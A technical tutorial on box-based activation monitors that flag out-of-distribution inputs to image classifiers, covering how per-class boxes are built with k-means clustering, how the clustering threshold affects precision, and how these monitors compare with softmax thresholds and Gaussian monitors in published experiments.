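# Box, zonotope and convex-hull monitors built from a neural network's per-class activations

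## What is an activation monitor, and what does it mean to enclose activations in a shape?

An activation monitor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network and checks whether the network's internal values resemble those the training data produced. If they do, the monitor accepts the network's prediction; otherwise it rejects the prediction and issues a warning. Box, zonotope and convex-hull monitors treat the internal values as a point in space, enclose the training points in simple shapes, and test whether the new point lies inside one. Much of the interest comes from designers of perception systems for cars and trains. When such a system mistakes a pedestrian for a car, the vehicle has no correct answer to compare against, so any check has to be indirect.

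### No output for "none of these"

A classifier has a fixed list of classes. For each input it computes one number per class, and its prediction is the class with the largest number. Nothing in that procedure can yield "none of these". Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, give the example of a scooter that a network labels as a car. An input that belongs to none of the classes in the training data is a *novel input*. Novel inputs are one kind of *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, the general name for inputs that do not resemble the training data; *in-distribution* (ID) inputs do resemble it. (How much resemblance it takes is a question without an agreed answer.)

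Rejecting low-confidence predictions is not enough, because a classifier can be highly confident about an input unlike its training data. Most classifiers end in a softmax function, which exponentiates the number for each class and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs add up to 1 and people can read them as probabilities. But these probabilities cover only the known classes, so a digit classifier given a picture of a shoe still spreads 100% over the ten digits, often unevenly. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained classifiers on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). About 4,000 of the pictures received a digit label with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Clothing was the only kind of OOD input in that experiment, which the tutorial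 acknowledges is not a principled way to collect test data.

### Layers and feature vectors

A network computes its class numbers in stages, or layers. Each layer is a row of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a simple function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, explain their monitor on a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons in the middle layer:

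n₁ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)

n₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂)

For the input (0.5, 0.6), the neurons take the values 0.38 and 0.51. The last layer then computes 1.1n₁ + 0.2n₂ = 0.52 for the first class and 0.1n₁ + 0.8n₂ = 0.446 for the second, so the network predicts the first class. The pair (0.38, 0.51) is this input's *feature vector*, the list of neuron values that one input produces at a chosen layer, called the *watched layer*. The list is longer in real networks. For example, the watched layer of the digit classifier in the 2018 work had 40 neurons.

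The toy network also shows that a classifier can be very confident about an input far from its training data. With a softmax on its outputs, the network assigns the input (0.5, 0.6) to the first class with a probability of about 0.52. Multiplying the input by 100 raises the outputs to 52 and 44.6 and the probability to 0.999, although no training input was anywhere near (50, 60). *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers almost always give high confidence far from their training data. A check on the watched layer would easily catch this input, because its feature vector is (38, 51), while every training vector of that class has both coordinates below 0.6.

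That example makes the method look especially effective because the input is so far away. For realistic inputs, the monitor depends on an assumption that Henzinger and colleagues state explicitly: layers close to the output carry high-level information, and their values are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) similarly hypothesize that in-distribution inputs concentrate in a typical region of feature space and out-of-distribution inputs tend to fall farther from it.

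Training gives some reason to believe this about the *known* classes, since the last layer has to tell them apart, but much less reason to believe it about a class the network never saw. If the training data had no scooters, nothing in training pushes their feature vectors away from those of cars. Late layers also lose information. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint. They trained a classifier to detect traffic in the adjacent lanes from the network's late layers, but it did about as well as a coin flip. They attributed this to a tendency of networks with a large input and a small output to drop whatever doesn't affect the output. If so, an input can be unusual in a way that the network has already dropped. Its feature vector then looks ordinary, and no shape around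 the training vectors will exclude it.

### Abstractions, and where they come from

A new input will almost never exactly reproduce a feature vector from training, so a monitor needs a rule for which other vectors to accept. It can accept any vector that lies inside an *abstraction* of the training vectors. An abstraction of a finite set of feature vectors is a simple infinite set that contains all of them. An *abstract domain* is the family of shapes from which abstractions come, together with the operations on those shapes. The simplest family used here is the *box*, a product of intervals, one for each neuron. Octagons, zonotopes and convex hulls fit more tightly but require more computation.

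These terms come from the analysis of computer programs. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces the idea to a 1973 summer school, where Radhia Cousot watched Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing invariants, statements that hold whenever execution reaches a given point. She thought of calculating them instead, starting with intervals to keep the calculation feasible. She and Patrick Cousot published the method at a symposium in 1976.

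For a loop that starts with i = 1 and adds 1 while i is less than m, the analysis tracks an interval for i that grows from [1, 1] to [1, 2] to [1, 3]. To avoid following every step, the analysis raises the unstable upper bound to the largest integer the machine can hold, and a further pass lowers it using the test i < m. Cousot (2008) notes in *Abstract Interpretation* that intervals were the first infinite abstract domain. Octagons and general polyhedra came later.

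The Cousots proved that their intervals contain every value a variable can take in any execution of the program. Monitors use the same kinds of shapes without such a proof. A monitor's box contains only the values that a finite set of training inputs produced, which is a much weaker property. In the Audi work, Cheng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of set. The first is certain to contain the feature vector of every possible input, but those inputs include images of pure noise, and the set may be too coarse to prove anything useful. The second encloses only the training vectors, and a monitor checks at runtime for inputs that fall outside it. This set is smaller and more useful, but it may well leave out vectors that legitimate inputs will produce.

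A monitor must be able to build a shape from given vectors and check whether a new vector lies inside it. Usually it must also be able to enlarge the shape. In the toy network, the four training inputs of the first class have the feature vectors (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for this class spans the lowest to the highest value of each neuron, which is [0.3, 0.52] for the first neuron and [0.45, 0.51] for the second. Storing the box takes two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of training inputs.

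The *membership check* compares each value of a new feature vector with its interval. In the slides for their paper, Henzinger and colleagues show two new inputs that the network assigns to the first class, with feature vectors (0.5, 0.51) and (0.2, 0.24). The first vector lies in the box, on its upper edge, so the monitor accepts it. The second lies below both intervals, so the monitor rejects it.

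*Enlargement* widens the box by a margin, because the activations of a legitimate new input may fall slightly outside the range seen in training. With a margin of 0.05 on every side, the intervals become [0.25, 0.57] and [0.40, 0.56], and the point (0.2, 0.24) is still outside the box.

A similar statistical method computes each neuron's mean and standard deviation and rejects values more than three standard deviations from the mean. This rule relies on an assumed distribution, and under a Gaussian it excludes about 0.3% of ordinary values by design. A box includes every training value without assuming a distribution, but a single extreme training input can permanently widen a neuron's interval.

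### From on/off patterns to boxes

The first monitors in this line stored on/off patterns of neurons instead of boxes. In their 2018 paper (published at a conference in 2019), Cheng and colleagues counted a neuron as on if its value was above 0 and off otherwise. For each class, they stored the patterns of all correctly classified training images. They then enlarged this set using Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. With a distance of 2, the monitor also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most two positions.

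They wanted an abstraction that is "abstract enough, but not too abstract", and their results show how hard that is to achieve. Their digit classifier got 1.19% of the validation images wrong. Without enlargement, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and 10.7% of the flagged images were errors. When the abstraction was enlarged to a distance of 2, the monitor flagged only 0.6% of the images, and 31.66% of those were errors. A warning was therefore more likely to indicate an error, but these figures imply that the share of all the network's errors that the monitor flagged fell from about two-thirds to about a sixth.

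Two groups independently introduced boxes in 2019. The Audi team needed bounds on the neurons to prove properties of the network. If a neuron's values in training ran from −0.1 to 0.6, they assumed in the proof that it would stay within [−0.1, 0.6] and checked this at runtime. They soon found plain boxes too coarse for their proofs, and in some cases also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. Henzinger and colleagues wanted to detect novel inputs, and gave each class its own boxes, usually several, one for each cluster of training vectors. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) gives one generic algorithm for monitors that store either a minimum and maximum for each neuron or a set of on/off words.

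Boxes keep information about the magnitude of activations, which an on/off monitor discards. For example, it turns the vector (0.1, 0, 2.1, −1.5, 3.3) into (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), so 0.1 and 3.3 both become 1. In the toy network, all four training vectors of the first class have the pattern (1, 1), and so does (0.2, 0.24). An on/off monitor therefore accepts this last vector, although the box rejects it.

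A set of on/off patterns has an advantage over a single box around the same vectors, because it records which neurons were on together. For example, if one neuron was on in training only when another was off, the patterns preserve that fact and the box loses it. Using several boxes per class recovers some of this information.

Boxes also scale better. Cheng and colleagues stored their patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph for sets of bit strings, which in practice can handle at most about 200 neurons. When Henzinger and colleagues tried it on a layer of 84 neurons, they ran out of memory at 8 GB. On the digit benchmark, they report that training took 8 seconds for their own monitor on four layers and 48 seconds for the on/off monitor on one. The 8 seconds seems to exclude clustering, which they list separately at 159 seconds. Their monitor is more clearly faster at runtime,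 taking 2 seconds for 10,000 test images, compared with 17 for the on/off monitor.

### False alarms, misses and two summary measures

A monitor's error is either a *false alarm*, where it rejects an input that it should accept, or a *miss*, where it accepts one that it should reject. Authors differ on what "should" means. Henzinger and colleagues go by whether the prediction is correct, so accepting a wrong label is a miss even if the input is not novel, such as a badly written 7. In benchmarks for OOD detection, what the monitor should do depends only on whether the input is ID or OOD.

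A monitor can easily avoid one kind of error by making more of the other. If it rejects every input, for example, it never misses an OOD input. For detectors that give each input an anomaly score, researchers therefore report measures that account for this trade-off. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The original box monitor only accepts or rejects each input, so it needs a graded score before researchers can use these measures to compare it with other detectors.

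Suppose twenty correctly classified ID inputs have the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 19 and 30, and five OOD inputs have the scores 10.5, 17.5, 35, 40 and 50. A detector that rejects everything above 20 raises a false alarm on one of the twenty ID inputs (5%) and misses two of the five OOD inputs (40%). Since that threshold accepts exactly 95% of the ID inputs, FPR95 is also 40%. AUROC is the fraction of the 100 possible OOD-ID pairs in which the OOD input has the higher score. The OOD input at 10.5 outscores ten ID inputs, the one at 17.5 outscores seventeen, and the other three outscore all twenty, which gives 87 pairs and an AUROC of 0.87.

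The meaning of "positive" varies, so false positive rates can measure different errors. People who build monitors call a *rejection* positive, as a doctor calls a test positive when it finds the disease. Their false positive is a false alarm, and its rate in the example is 5%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines FPR95 with *ID inputs* as positive, so its false positive is a miss, meaning an accepted OOD input, and the rate is 40%. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) also reports a false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but with OOD inputs as the positive class. The detector must then reject 95% of the OOD inputs, which in the example means all five, and it also rejects ten of the twenty ID inputs, giving a false positive rate of 50%. AUROC is 0.87 under either choice, provided the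 direction of the score is flipped along with the labels.

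## How is a per-class box monitor built and run?

The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues consists of two short algorithms. The first runs once, after the network is trained, and produces a list of boxes for each class. The second runs on every new input and checks the input's feature vector against one of those lists. Neither algorithm changes the network or depends on how it was trained, but both need to read the watched layer, so someone who can see only the network's predictions can't use this monitor.

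### Building the boxes

The construction algorithm needs the set of classes, a labelled dataset D and the clustering threshold τ. D is usually the training data, but other labelled data for the same classes will also do. For each class y, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It runs the network on D and keeps the feature vector of every input that has the label y and that the network also assigns to y. If watch(x, ℓ) is the feature vector of input x at layer ℓ, the result is the set W_y = {watch(x, ℓ) : (x, y) ∈ D and classify(x) = y}.
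2. It divides W_y into clusters of nearby vectors.
3. It fits the tightest box to each cluster and adds the box to the list for y.

The first step drops every input the network misclassifies, as Cheng and colleagues had done for their on/off patterns. Henzinger and colleagues don't think this choice matters much for detecting novel inputs, but dropping these inputs reduced the number of misses in their experiments. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, instead use the misclassified inputs to give each class a second set of boxes, built from inputs the network wrongly assigned to that class. If a new vector lies in a box of each kind, their monitor returns "uncertainty" instead of accepting.

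For the second step, Henzinger and colleagues use k-means, which places k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. K-means needs k in advance, so the algorithm adds clusters one at a time until the relative improvement in fit drops below τ. A monitor can skip clustering and use one box per class, but Henzinger and colleagues found that clustering can make it much more precise.

A small example from Wu and colleagues shows why. Their network has two neurons in the watched layer, and the correctly classified inputs of class 1 produce the vectors (0.08, 0.06), (0.18, 0.16), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.7). A single box around all four is [0.08, 0.8] × [0.06, 0.7]. The network mistakes two inputs of class 2 for class 1, and their vectors, (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38), lie in the empty middle of this box, so the monitor would accept both mistakes. Grouping the four class 1 vectors into two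 clusters gives the boxes [0.08, 0.18] × [0.06, 0.16] and [0.7, 0.8] × [0.6, 0.7]. Together they cover about 4% of the single box's area, and both mistakes fall outside them.

The third step takes little computation or memory, because a program can go through a cluster's vectors one by one, update a running minimum and maximum for each neuron, and then discard each vector. Clustering is harder to do this way because ordinary k-means needs all the vectors at once, but Henzinger and colleagues point out that an online clustering method could replace it.

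*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) keeps the clusters but combines the boxes with intervals from a Gaussian fitted to each neuron's values, because a single outlier in the training images affects those intervals much less than it affects the boxes.

### Checking a new input

At runtime, the network processes the input once to produce both the predicted class y and the feature vector v. The monitor then checks the boxes of class y one by one and accepts the prediction as soon as it finds a box that contains v. If none does, it rejects the prediction. For a box to contain v, every neuron's value must lie within that same box's interval for the neuron.

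The toy network from the previous section has nine training inputs. Four belong to the first class, whose box is [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. The other five belong to the second class. They are (0.7, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2), (0.7, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2), and their feature vectors are (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39). With one cluster per class, the box of the second class is therefore [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39].

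Suppose the new input is (0.8, 0.2). Its feature vector is (0, 0.36), and the last layer computes 0.072 for the first class and 0.288 for the second. The network predicts the second class, and the feature vector lies in that class's box, so the monitor accepts the input. For the input (0.9, 0.5), the feature vector is (0.22, 0.57) and the outputs are 0.356 and 0.478. The network again predicts the second class, but both feature values are above the intervals of that class's box, so the monitor rejects the input.

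An input of about (0.63, 0.53) produces the feature vector (0.3, 0.51), which lies in a corner of the first class's box. The outputs are 0.432 for the first class and 0.438 for the second, so the network narrowly predicts the second class. The monitor checks only the second class's box, which ends at 0.04 for the first neuron, and rejects the input. The feature vector conflicts with the prediction because it resembles training vectors of the first class.

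In the toy network such conflicts are rare. The last layer computes its outputs from the watched vector alone and gives the first class the higher output whenever n₁ is greater than 0.6n₂, which is true in all but a tiny corner of the first class's box. Conflicts can occur more easily in real networks, especially if the watched layer is further from the output. Henzinger and colleagues plot two neurons of a digit classifier trained on two digits, with three boxes for each digit. In this projection, a few images of a digit it wasn't trained on fall inside the boxes of one of the trained digits. Even if these images also lie inside those boxes in all 40 dimensions, the monitor will reject them whenever the network assigns them to the other trained digit, whereas a monitor that accepted a vector in *any* class's box would miss them.

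### Watching several layers

The monitor can cover several layers in two ways. It can keep a separate set of boxes for each layer and accept an input only if every layer's check accepts it. Or it can join the feature vectors from all the monitored layers into one vector per input, then cluster the joined vectors and build boxes around the clusters.

Separate monitors for each layer and a single monitor on the layers' joined vectors are equivalent when each class has one box, because a box bounds every neuron separately. They can differ when a class is split into clusters, each with its own box. For example, the inputs of a class might form two groups, with one neuron in each of two layers having the value 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. If a new input produces 0.1 in the earlier layer and 0.9 in the later one, separate monitors accept it, since each value falls inside one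 of its own layer's boxes. The monitor on the joined vectors has one box around (0.1, 0.1) and another around (0.9, 0.9), so it rejects (0.1, 0.9).

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that joining the layers' vectors is more precise, but they chose a separate monitor for each layer. Their first reason is that each layer computes its values from the layer before, which they think makes dependencies between layers less important to record. Their second is the "curse of dimensionality". In spaces with very many dimensions, distances between points tend to become similar, which makes it hard for k-means to find clusters. For methods that cluster, the second reason seems stronger than the first, which they do not test.

 

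Requiring every layer to accept an input can only add rejections, both correct and false. If four layers each raised a false alarm on 3% of good inputs, independently, the combination would reject about 11% of them. On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues tried every combination of the last three hidden layers. More layers gave more warnings, and most of the additional warnings were correct. The last hidden layer alone did about as well as the combinations when the network had been trained on many of the ten digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, no single layer did as well as all three together.

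In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues tested a related monitor that uses the same rule for combining layers but replaces the boxes with a Gaussian for each neuron. On the digit network, it detected 44.6% of the novel inputs from layer 5 alone and 73.5% from layer 8, the one nearest the output. Monitoring layers 5 to 8 together raised detection to 80.0%, but the share of warnings that were false rose from 6.4% for layer 8 alone to 9.8%. Most of the improvement over layer 5 therefore came from choosing a late layer rather than from combining layers.

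According to Henzinger and colleagues' slides, the box monitor in their main experiments covered the last four layers on MNIST (283 neurons), the last five on Fashion-MNIST (602) and the last four on CIFAR-10 (826). On traffic signs, it covered only the last hidden layer (84).

### A softmax threshold as a box

The simplest alternative to the box monitor rejects a prediction if its softmax probability is below some threshold α. Henzinger and colleagues show that this rule is a special case of the box monitor. It watches the output layer and has exactly one box per class. The box for class i has the interval [α, 1] in dimension i and (−∞, ∞) in every other dimension. With three classes and α = 0.9, the box for the second class is (−∞, ∞) × [0.9, 1] × (−∞, ∞). It contains the output (0.05, 0.93, 0.02) but not (0.3, 0.65, 0.05).

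This box's bounds come from a person's choice of α, whereas the fitted box's bounds come from data. In the toy network, a threshold of 0.9 rejects the training input (0.5, 0.6), which the fitted box accepts. If the input is multiplied by 100, the threshold accepts it and the fitted box rejects it.

Henzinger and colleagues also tried applying the threshold as a second test to inputs the boxes accepted. They found no combination that was clearly better, and suggest that this may be because the threshold is a special case of their method. This explanation is not very convincing, because a particular monitor with boxes fitted to hidden layers does not include the threshold rule, even though the broader family of box monitors does. The two checks could easily have caught different inputs.

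### The 2020 experiments

Henzinger and colleagues withheld some classes from training so that they could test the monitor on inputs that were certain to be novel. From a dataset with n classes, they trained a network on the first k, built the monitor from the same training images, and ran both on the test images of all n classes. They repeated this for different values of k, starting at 2. Changing the order of the classes made no significant difference.

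Besides MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which also has ten classes, they used CIFAR-10, which has colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and GTSRB, which has 43 German traffic signs. They report GTSRB results for up to 20 known signs. The two networks were small convolutional classifiers from Cheng and colleagues' earlier work. Test accuracy was 99% on MNIST and between 71% and 95% on CIFAR-10, depending on k.

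The experiments used a τ of 0.07 for the first three datasets. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to fill out the boxes, so their monitor used a coarser τ of 0.3 and boxes enlarged by 10%. The baselines were softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 and, for the digits and clothing, the on/off monitor.

The softmax thresholds did poorly when there were only a few known classes. With two classes, the highest probability can never be below 0.5, so the authors rescaled the thresholds to the possible range, which turns 0.9 into 0.95 for two classes and 0.91 for ten. This did not help enough, perhaps because the network's outputs for known and unknown classes were too similar. In a plot for a clothing classifier with three known classes, most inputs had a probability near 0 for at least one class, and often for two, and the pattern was much the same for the unknown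 class.

In one version of the experiment, the authors also used the test images of the known classes to build the boxes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because a box monitor cannot reject a correctly classified input whose vector went into its boxes. This version therefore doesn't measure performance on unseen data. The authors use it to imitate a monitor that has seen enough data for its boxes to stop growing. Detection often barely changed. In those cases, the boxes grew enough to take in the remaining legitimate images without taking in many more of the novel ones, which suggests that many of the false alarms came from a shortage of data.

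### Novel inputs and ordinary mistakes

In the bar charts for these experiments, a "true positive" is a wrong prediction that the monitor rejects. The text equates this with detecting a novel input. Wu and colleagues object that the count also includes inputs from known classes that the network misclassified and whose vectors fell outside the boxes.

How much this matters depends on k and the network. The MNIST network misclassifies about 1% of the images of known digits. If it was trained on nine of the ten digits, the test set contains about 1,000 novel images and about 90 ordinary mistakes, so the mixture does little harm. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If accuracy with nine known classes was 71%, the bottom of the reported range, the network misclassified about 2,600 of the 9,000 known images. Ordinary mistakes would then make up nearly three quarters of the images the monitor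 was supposed to reject, and the chart would show very little about how well the monitor detects novelty.

In the traffic-sign results, the network with 19 known signs made more wrong predictions in total than the one with 18, even though there was one fewer novel sign. Henzinger and colleagues traced this to the lower accuracy of the 19-sign network.

For a car that should not act on a wrong label, rejecting a misclassified input is as useful as rejecting a novel one, so it makes sense to count both kinds of error together. The objection applies to the claim about novelty detection. Wu and colleagues' evaluation doesn't fully separate the two kinds of error either. They count results for each predicted class on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, and note that a miss can be either a digit of another class or a picture of clothing.

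### Later tests of the same monitor

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the k-of-n procedure on all four datasets and counted only novel inputs as detections, which avoids the problem. Their Gaussian monitor checks whether each neuron's value lies within two standard deviations of its mean for the predicted class, and rejects an input if too few neurons pass. They adjusted the required number of neurons until the monitor's false alarm rate was close to that of the boxes. The Gaussian monitor then mostly performed about as well as the boxes or better, and it was clearly better on CIFAR-10.

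This is a little surprising, since the Gaussian monitor has no clusters and ignores which values occur together. One likely reason is that a box rejects a vector if a single neuron out of hundreds is slightly out of range, whereas the Gaussian monitor can still accept a vector with a few neurons out of range. The authors were not satisfied with either method and called the occasional low detection rates and high false alarm rates "problematic for industrial applications".

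Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, who invented the box monitor, compared it with a softmax threshold again in *Into the Unknown* (2020). The network starts with about half of the classes, a person labels the inputs that the monitor rejects, and the network learns new classes from the labels. On MNIST, 60% of the box monitor's warnings were correct, against 71% for a softmax threshold of 0.9. The threshold also did better on Fashion-MNIST (70% to 54%) and traffic signs (75% to 70%). The boxes did better on CIFAR-10 (61% to 53%) and narrowly better on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits (71% to 69%). Random warnings on Fashion-MNIST were correct 50% of the time, so the boxes' 54% is a weak result. These figures don't measure how many novel inputs each monitor missed, and the network kept changing during the test, so they don't directly contradict the earlier 2020 charts. But they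 make it hard to argue that boxes are generally better than a softmax threshold, which needs no fitting.

Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) report the worst result in *Monitizer*, which presents a tool for tuning and comparing 19 monitors. They trained a network on all ten digits and used random search to tune four monitors to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of the digits. The box monitor accepted 91% of the digits but detected none of the photographs and only 1% of the pictures of clothing. The Gaussian monitor detected 99% of the photographs and 91% of the clothing pictures, but accepted only 71% of the digits.

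The boxes did worse than chance, since a monitor that rejected 9% of all inputs at random would have caught about 9% of the photographs. Coarse boxes could explain this if the photographs produced ordinary values at the watched layers. Wu and colleagues, who also showed clothing to a digit network, found few false alarms and many misses at the output layer for most values of τ. But the random search may instead have chosen poor parameters. When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the box monitor was the best of the four on noisy digits and most kinds of distorted digits. They could not run it on CIFAR-10 because it ran out of memory on a machine with 190 GB. Henzinger and colleagues had run theirs on CIFAR-10 on a laptop with 8 GB, so the network or the implementation must have differed considerably.

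## How does the clustering threshold set the monitor's precision?

The clustering threshold τ is the main control over how coarse the monitor's boxes are. Raising τ gives each class fewer, larger boxes, which tends to cause more misses but fewer false alarms. Overly coarse boxes are one possible reason Azeem and colleagues' box monitor missed every photograph. Henzinger and colleagues used a τ of 0.07 or 0.3, depending on the dataset, but did not study how to choose it. Wu and colleagues proposed a way to measure its effect on the boxes, and Yahiaoui and colleagues later compared several clustering methods.

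### The empty space in a single box

Wu and colleagues use an example with five feature vectors in two groups. One group consists of (0.1, 0.5), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.2, 0.8), and the other of (0.6, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3). A single box around all five is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0], with an area of 0.72. Separate boxes around the groups are [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] and [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3], with areas of 0.05 and 0.04. So 87.5% of the single box lies outside both smaller boxes.

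The empty share can be much larger when there are more neurons. Suppose a class forms two groups, and each group spans 90% of the class's range on every one of 40 neurons. The groups are hard to tell apart on any one neuron, but each group's box has only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of the volume of the single box, so at least 97% of the single box is empty. A monitor that uses the single box would wrongly accept any OOD input whose feature vector falls in the empty part, but OOD inputs may rarely fall there, so the monitor won't necessarily miss 97% of them.

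### The stopping rule

K-means tries to place k centres so as to minimise the *inertia*, which is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors and the centres of their clusters:

inertia(k) = Σⱼ Σ_{x ∈ Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here Cⱼ is the j-th cluster and μⱼ is the mean of its vectors. The best possible inertia never rises when k increases, and it reaches 0 once every vector has its own cluster, so minimising it can't determine k. The monitor therefore looks at the *relative* improvement as it adds clusters, and stops at k clusters if

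1 − inertia(k+1) / inertia(k) < τ.

Suppose the inertias for one to four clusters are 100, 40, 30 and 28. Adding a second cluster reduces the inertia by 60%, adding a third reduces the remainder by 25%, and adding a fourth reduces it by a further 6.7%. The algorithm stops at two clusters when τ = 0.3, because 25% is below the threshold, and at three when τ = 0.07.

The rule tests only one additional cluster at a time, so it can stop too early. For example, a class might form ten tight groups of equal size, all equally far from each other, which is possible in nine or more dimensions. The inertias for one to ten clusters are roughly in the proportion 9, 8, 7, ..., 0. The first split reduces the inertia by only a ninth, or 11%, so with τ = 0.3 the class gets a single box, even though ten clusters would fit it almost perfectly. With τ = 0.07 the algorithm finds all ten, because each split reduces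 the inertia by a larger fraction than the one before.

### Clustering coverage

Before testing the monitor on any OOD inputs, one can estimate how much empty space a given τ removes. Wu and colleagues do this with *clustering coverage*, the share of the single box (the global box) that the clusters' boxes (local boxes) occupy. They count cells instead of computing volumes. If a class has m feature vectors, they divide each side of the global box into m equal parts, which gives mᵈ cells for d neurons, excluding neurons that had the same value for every vector. A local box counts as covering every cell it touches, even if only at the edge.

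Nobody has to go through the cells one by one. For each neuron, a program counts how many of the m parts the local box touches, and then it multiplies these counts. If the global box has the interval [a, b] for a neuron and the local box has [a′, b′], the count is

n = min(m, ⌊m(b′ − a)/(b − a)⌋ + 1) − ⌊m(a′ − a)/(b − a)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. If a′ = b′, the count is 1. The formula in the 2021 version of the work has its two terms the wrong way round, and even with the terms swapped it counts one part too many for a local box that starts at the global box's lower border. Katsaros and Nenzi (2023), in *Runtime Verification*, published a corrected version, which is equivalent to the formula above.

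The five vectors give a grid of 5 × 5 = 25 cells, each 0.18 wide and 0.16 high. The box [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0] lies within the first part of the first neuron's interval and touches the second to fifth parts of the second neuron's, so it covers 1 × 4 = 4 cells and has a coverage of 4/25, or 0.16. The other box covers 3 × 1 = 3 cells. Together they cover 7 of the 25 cells, so the clustering coverage is 0.28. This is more than twice their true share of the area, 12.5%, because every cell a box touches counts as fully covered.

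If local boxes overlap, adding up their cells counts some cells more than once, so the sum is an upper bound on the coverage. For a lower bound, Wu and colleagues subtract the coverage of the intersection of every pair of boxes from this sum. In the example the boxes don't intersect, so both bounds are 0.28. The lower bound can fail, because two boxes that don't intersect can still touch the same cell. This probably matters little in practice. At the output layer of Wu and colleagues' digit classifier, the two bounds differed by less than 0.1%, and the researchers use the average as their estimate.

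Coverage is easier to use for comparing values of τ than as an absolute measure. It depends on the number of neurons and vectors, so a monitor with a coverage of 0.01 at one layer may be coarser than one with 0.1 at another.

### The range of τ that matters

Coverage changes little when τ is close to 0 or 1, so Wu and colleagues search for the range in between. To find its upper end, τ_max, they repeatedly halve the interval from 0 to 1. At each step they cluster the vectors with τ set to the midpoint and compare the coverage with the coverage at τ = 1. If it is lower by more than a chosen tolerance, they continue in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. They stop when the interval is short enough. A similar search, which compares coverage with its value at τ = 0, finds the lower end, τ_min.

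The five vectors are few enough to work out every case, using the best possible clusters for each k:

| Clusters | Inertia | Improvement from adding one more | Clustering coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.072 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.218 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 77% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 0.20 |

With a coverage tolerance of 0.05, the search finds a τ_min of about 0.50 and a τ_max of about 0.80. Any τ between them gives the two obvious clusters, and a higher τ gives one. A τ below 0.50 gives five, because once the algorithm accepts the third cluster, the later improvements are even larger. Henzinger and colleagues used values of 0.07 and 0.3, both of which would put every vector here in its own cluster, so the same τ can have very different effects on different data.

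The search needs a new clustering at every step, and clustering is the slowest part of building a monitor. In the experiments of Henzinger and colleagues, it took between 82% and 95% of the construction time, depending on the dataset. Wu and colleagues avoid some of this work by storing earlier results. A smaller τ never leads to fewer clusters than a larger one, so a program that tries values in descending order can start from the last k instead of from 1.

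### Boxes around the network's mistakes

Another sign that boxes are too coarse is that they contain inputs the network is known to have got wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second set of boxes to each class. The *correct boxes* of a class are those of the original monitor, and its *incorrect boxes* enclose the vectors of training inputs that the network wrongly assigned to it. For a new input, the monitor checks both sets for the predicted class and has three possible verdicts:

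- accept, if the feature vector lies in a correct box and in no incorrect box;
- uncertain, if it lies in a correct box and also in an incorrect box;
- reject, if it lies in no correct box.

The incorrect boxes never change a rejection. All they can do is turn some acceptances into "uncertain".

In the small network from the previous section, the incorrect box around the two inputs mistaken for class 1 is [0.29, 0.39] × [0.28, 0.38]. It lies entirely inside the single correct box, [0.08, 0.8] × [0.06, 0.7], so the monitor returns "uncertain" for both mistakes. With two clusters, the correct boxes no longer overlap the incorrect box, so the monitor returns "reject" for both. Clustering also helps with vectors that resemble no known mistake. For example, (0.5, 0.5) lies inside the single correct box and outside the incorrect one, so the single-box monitor accepts it, while the two-cluster monitor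 rejects it.

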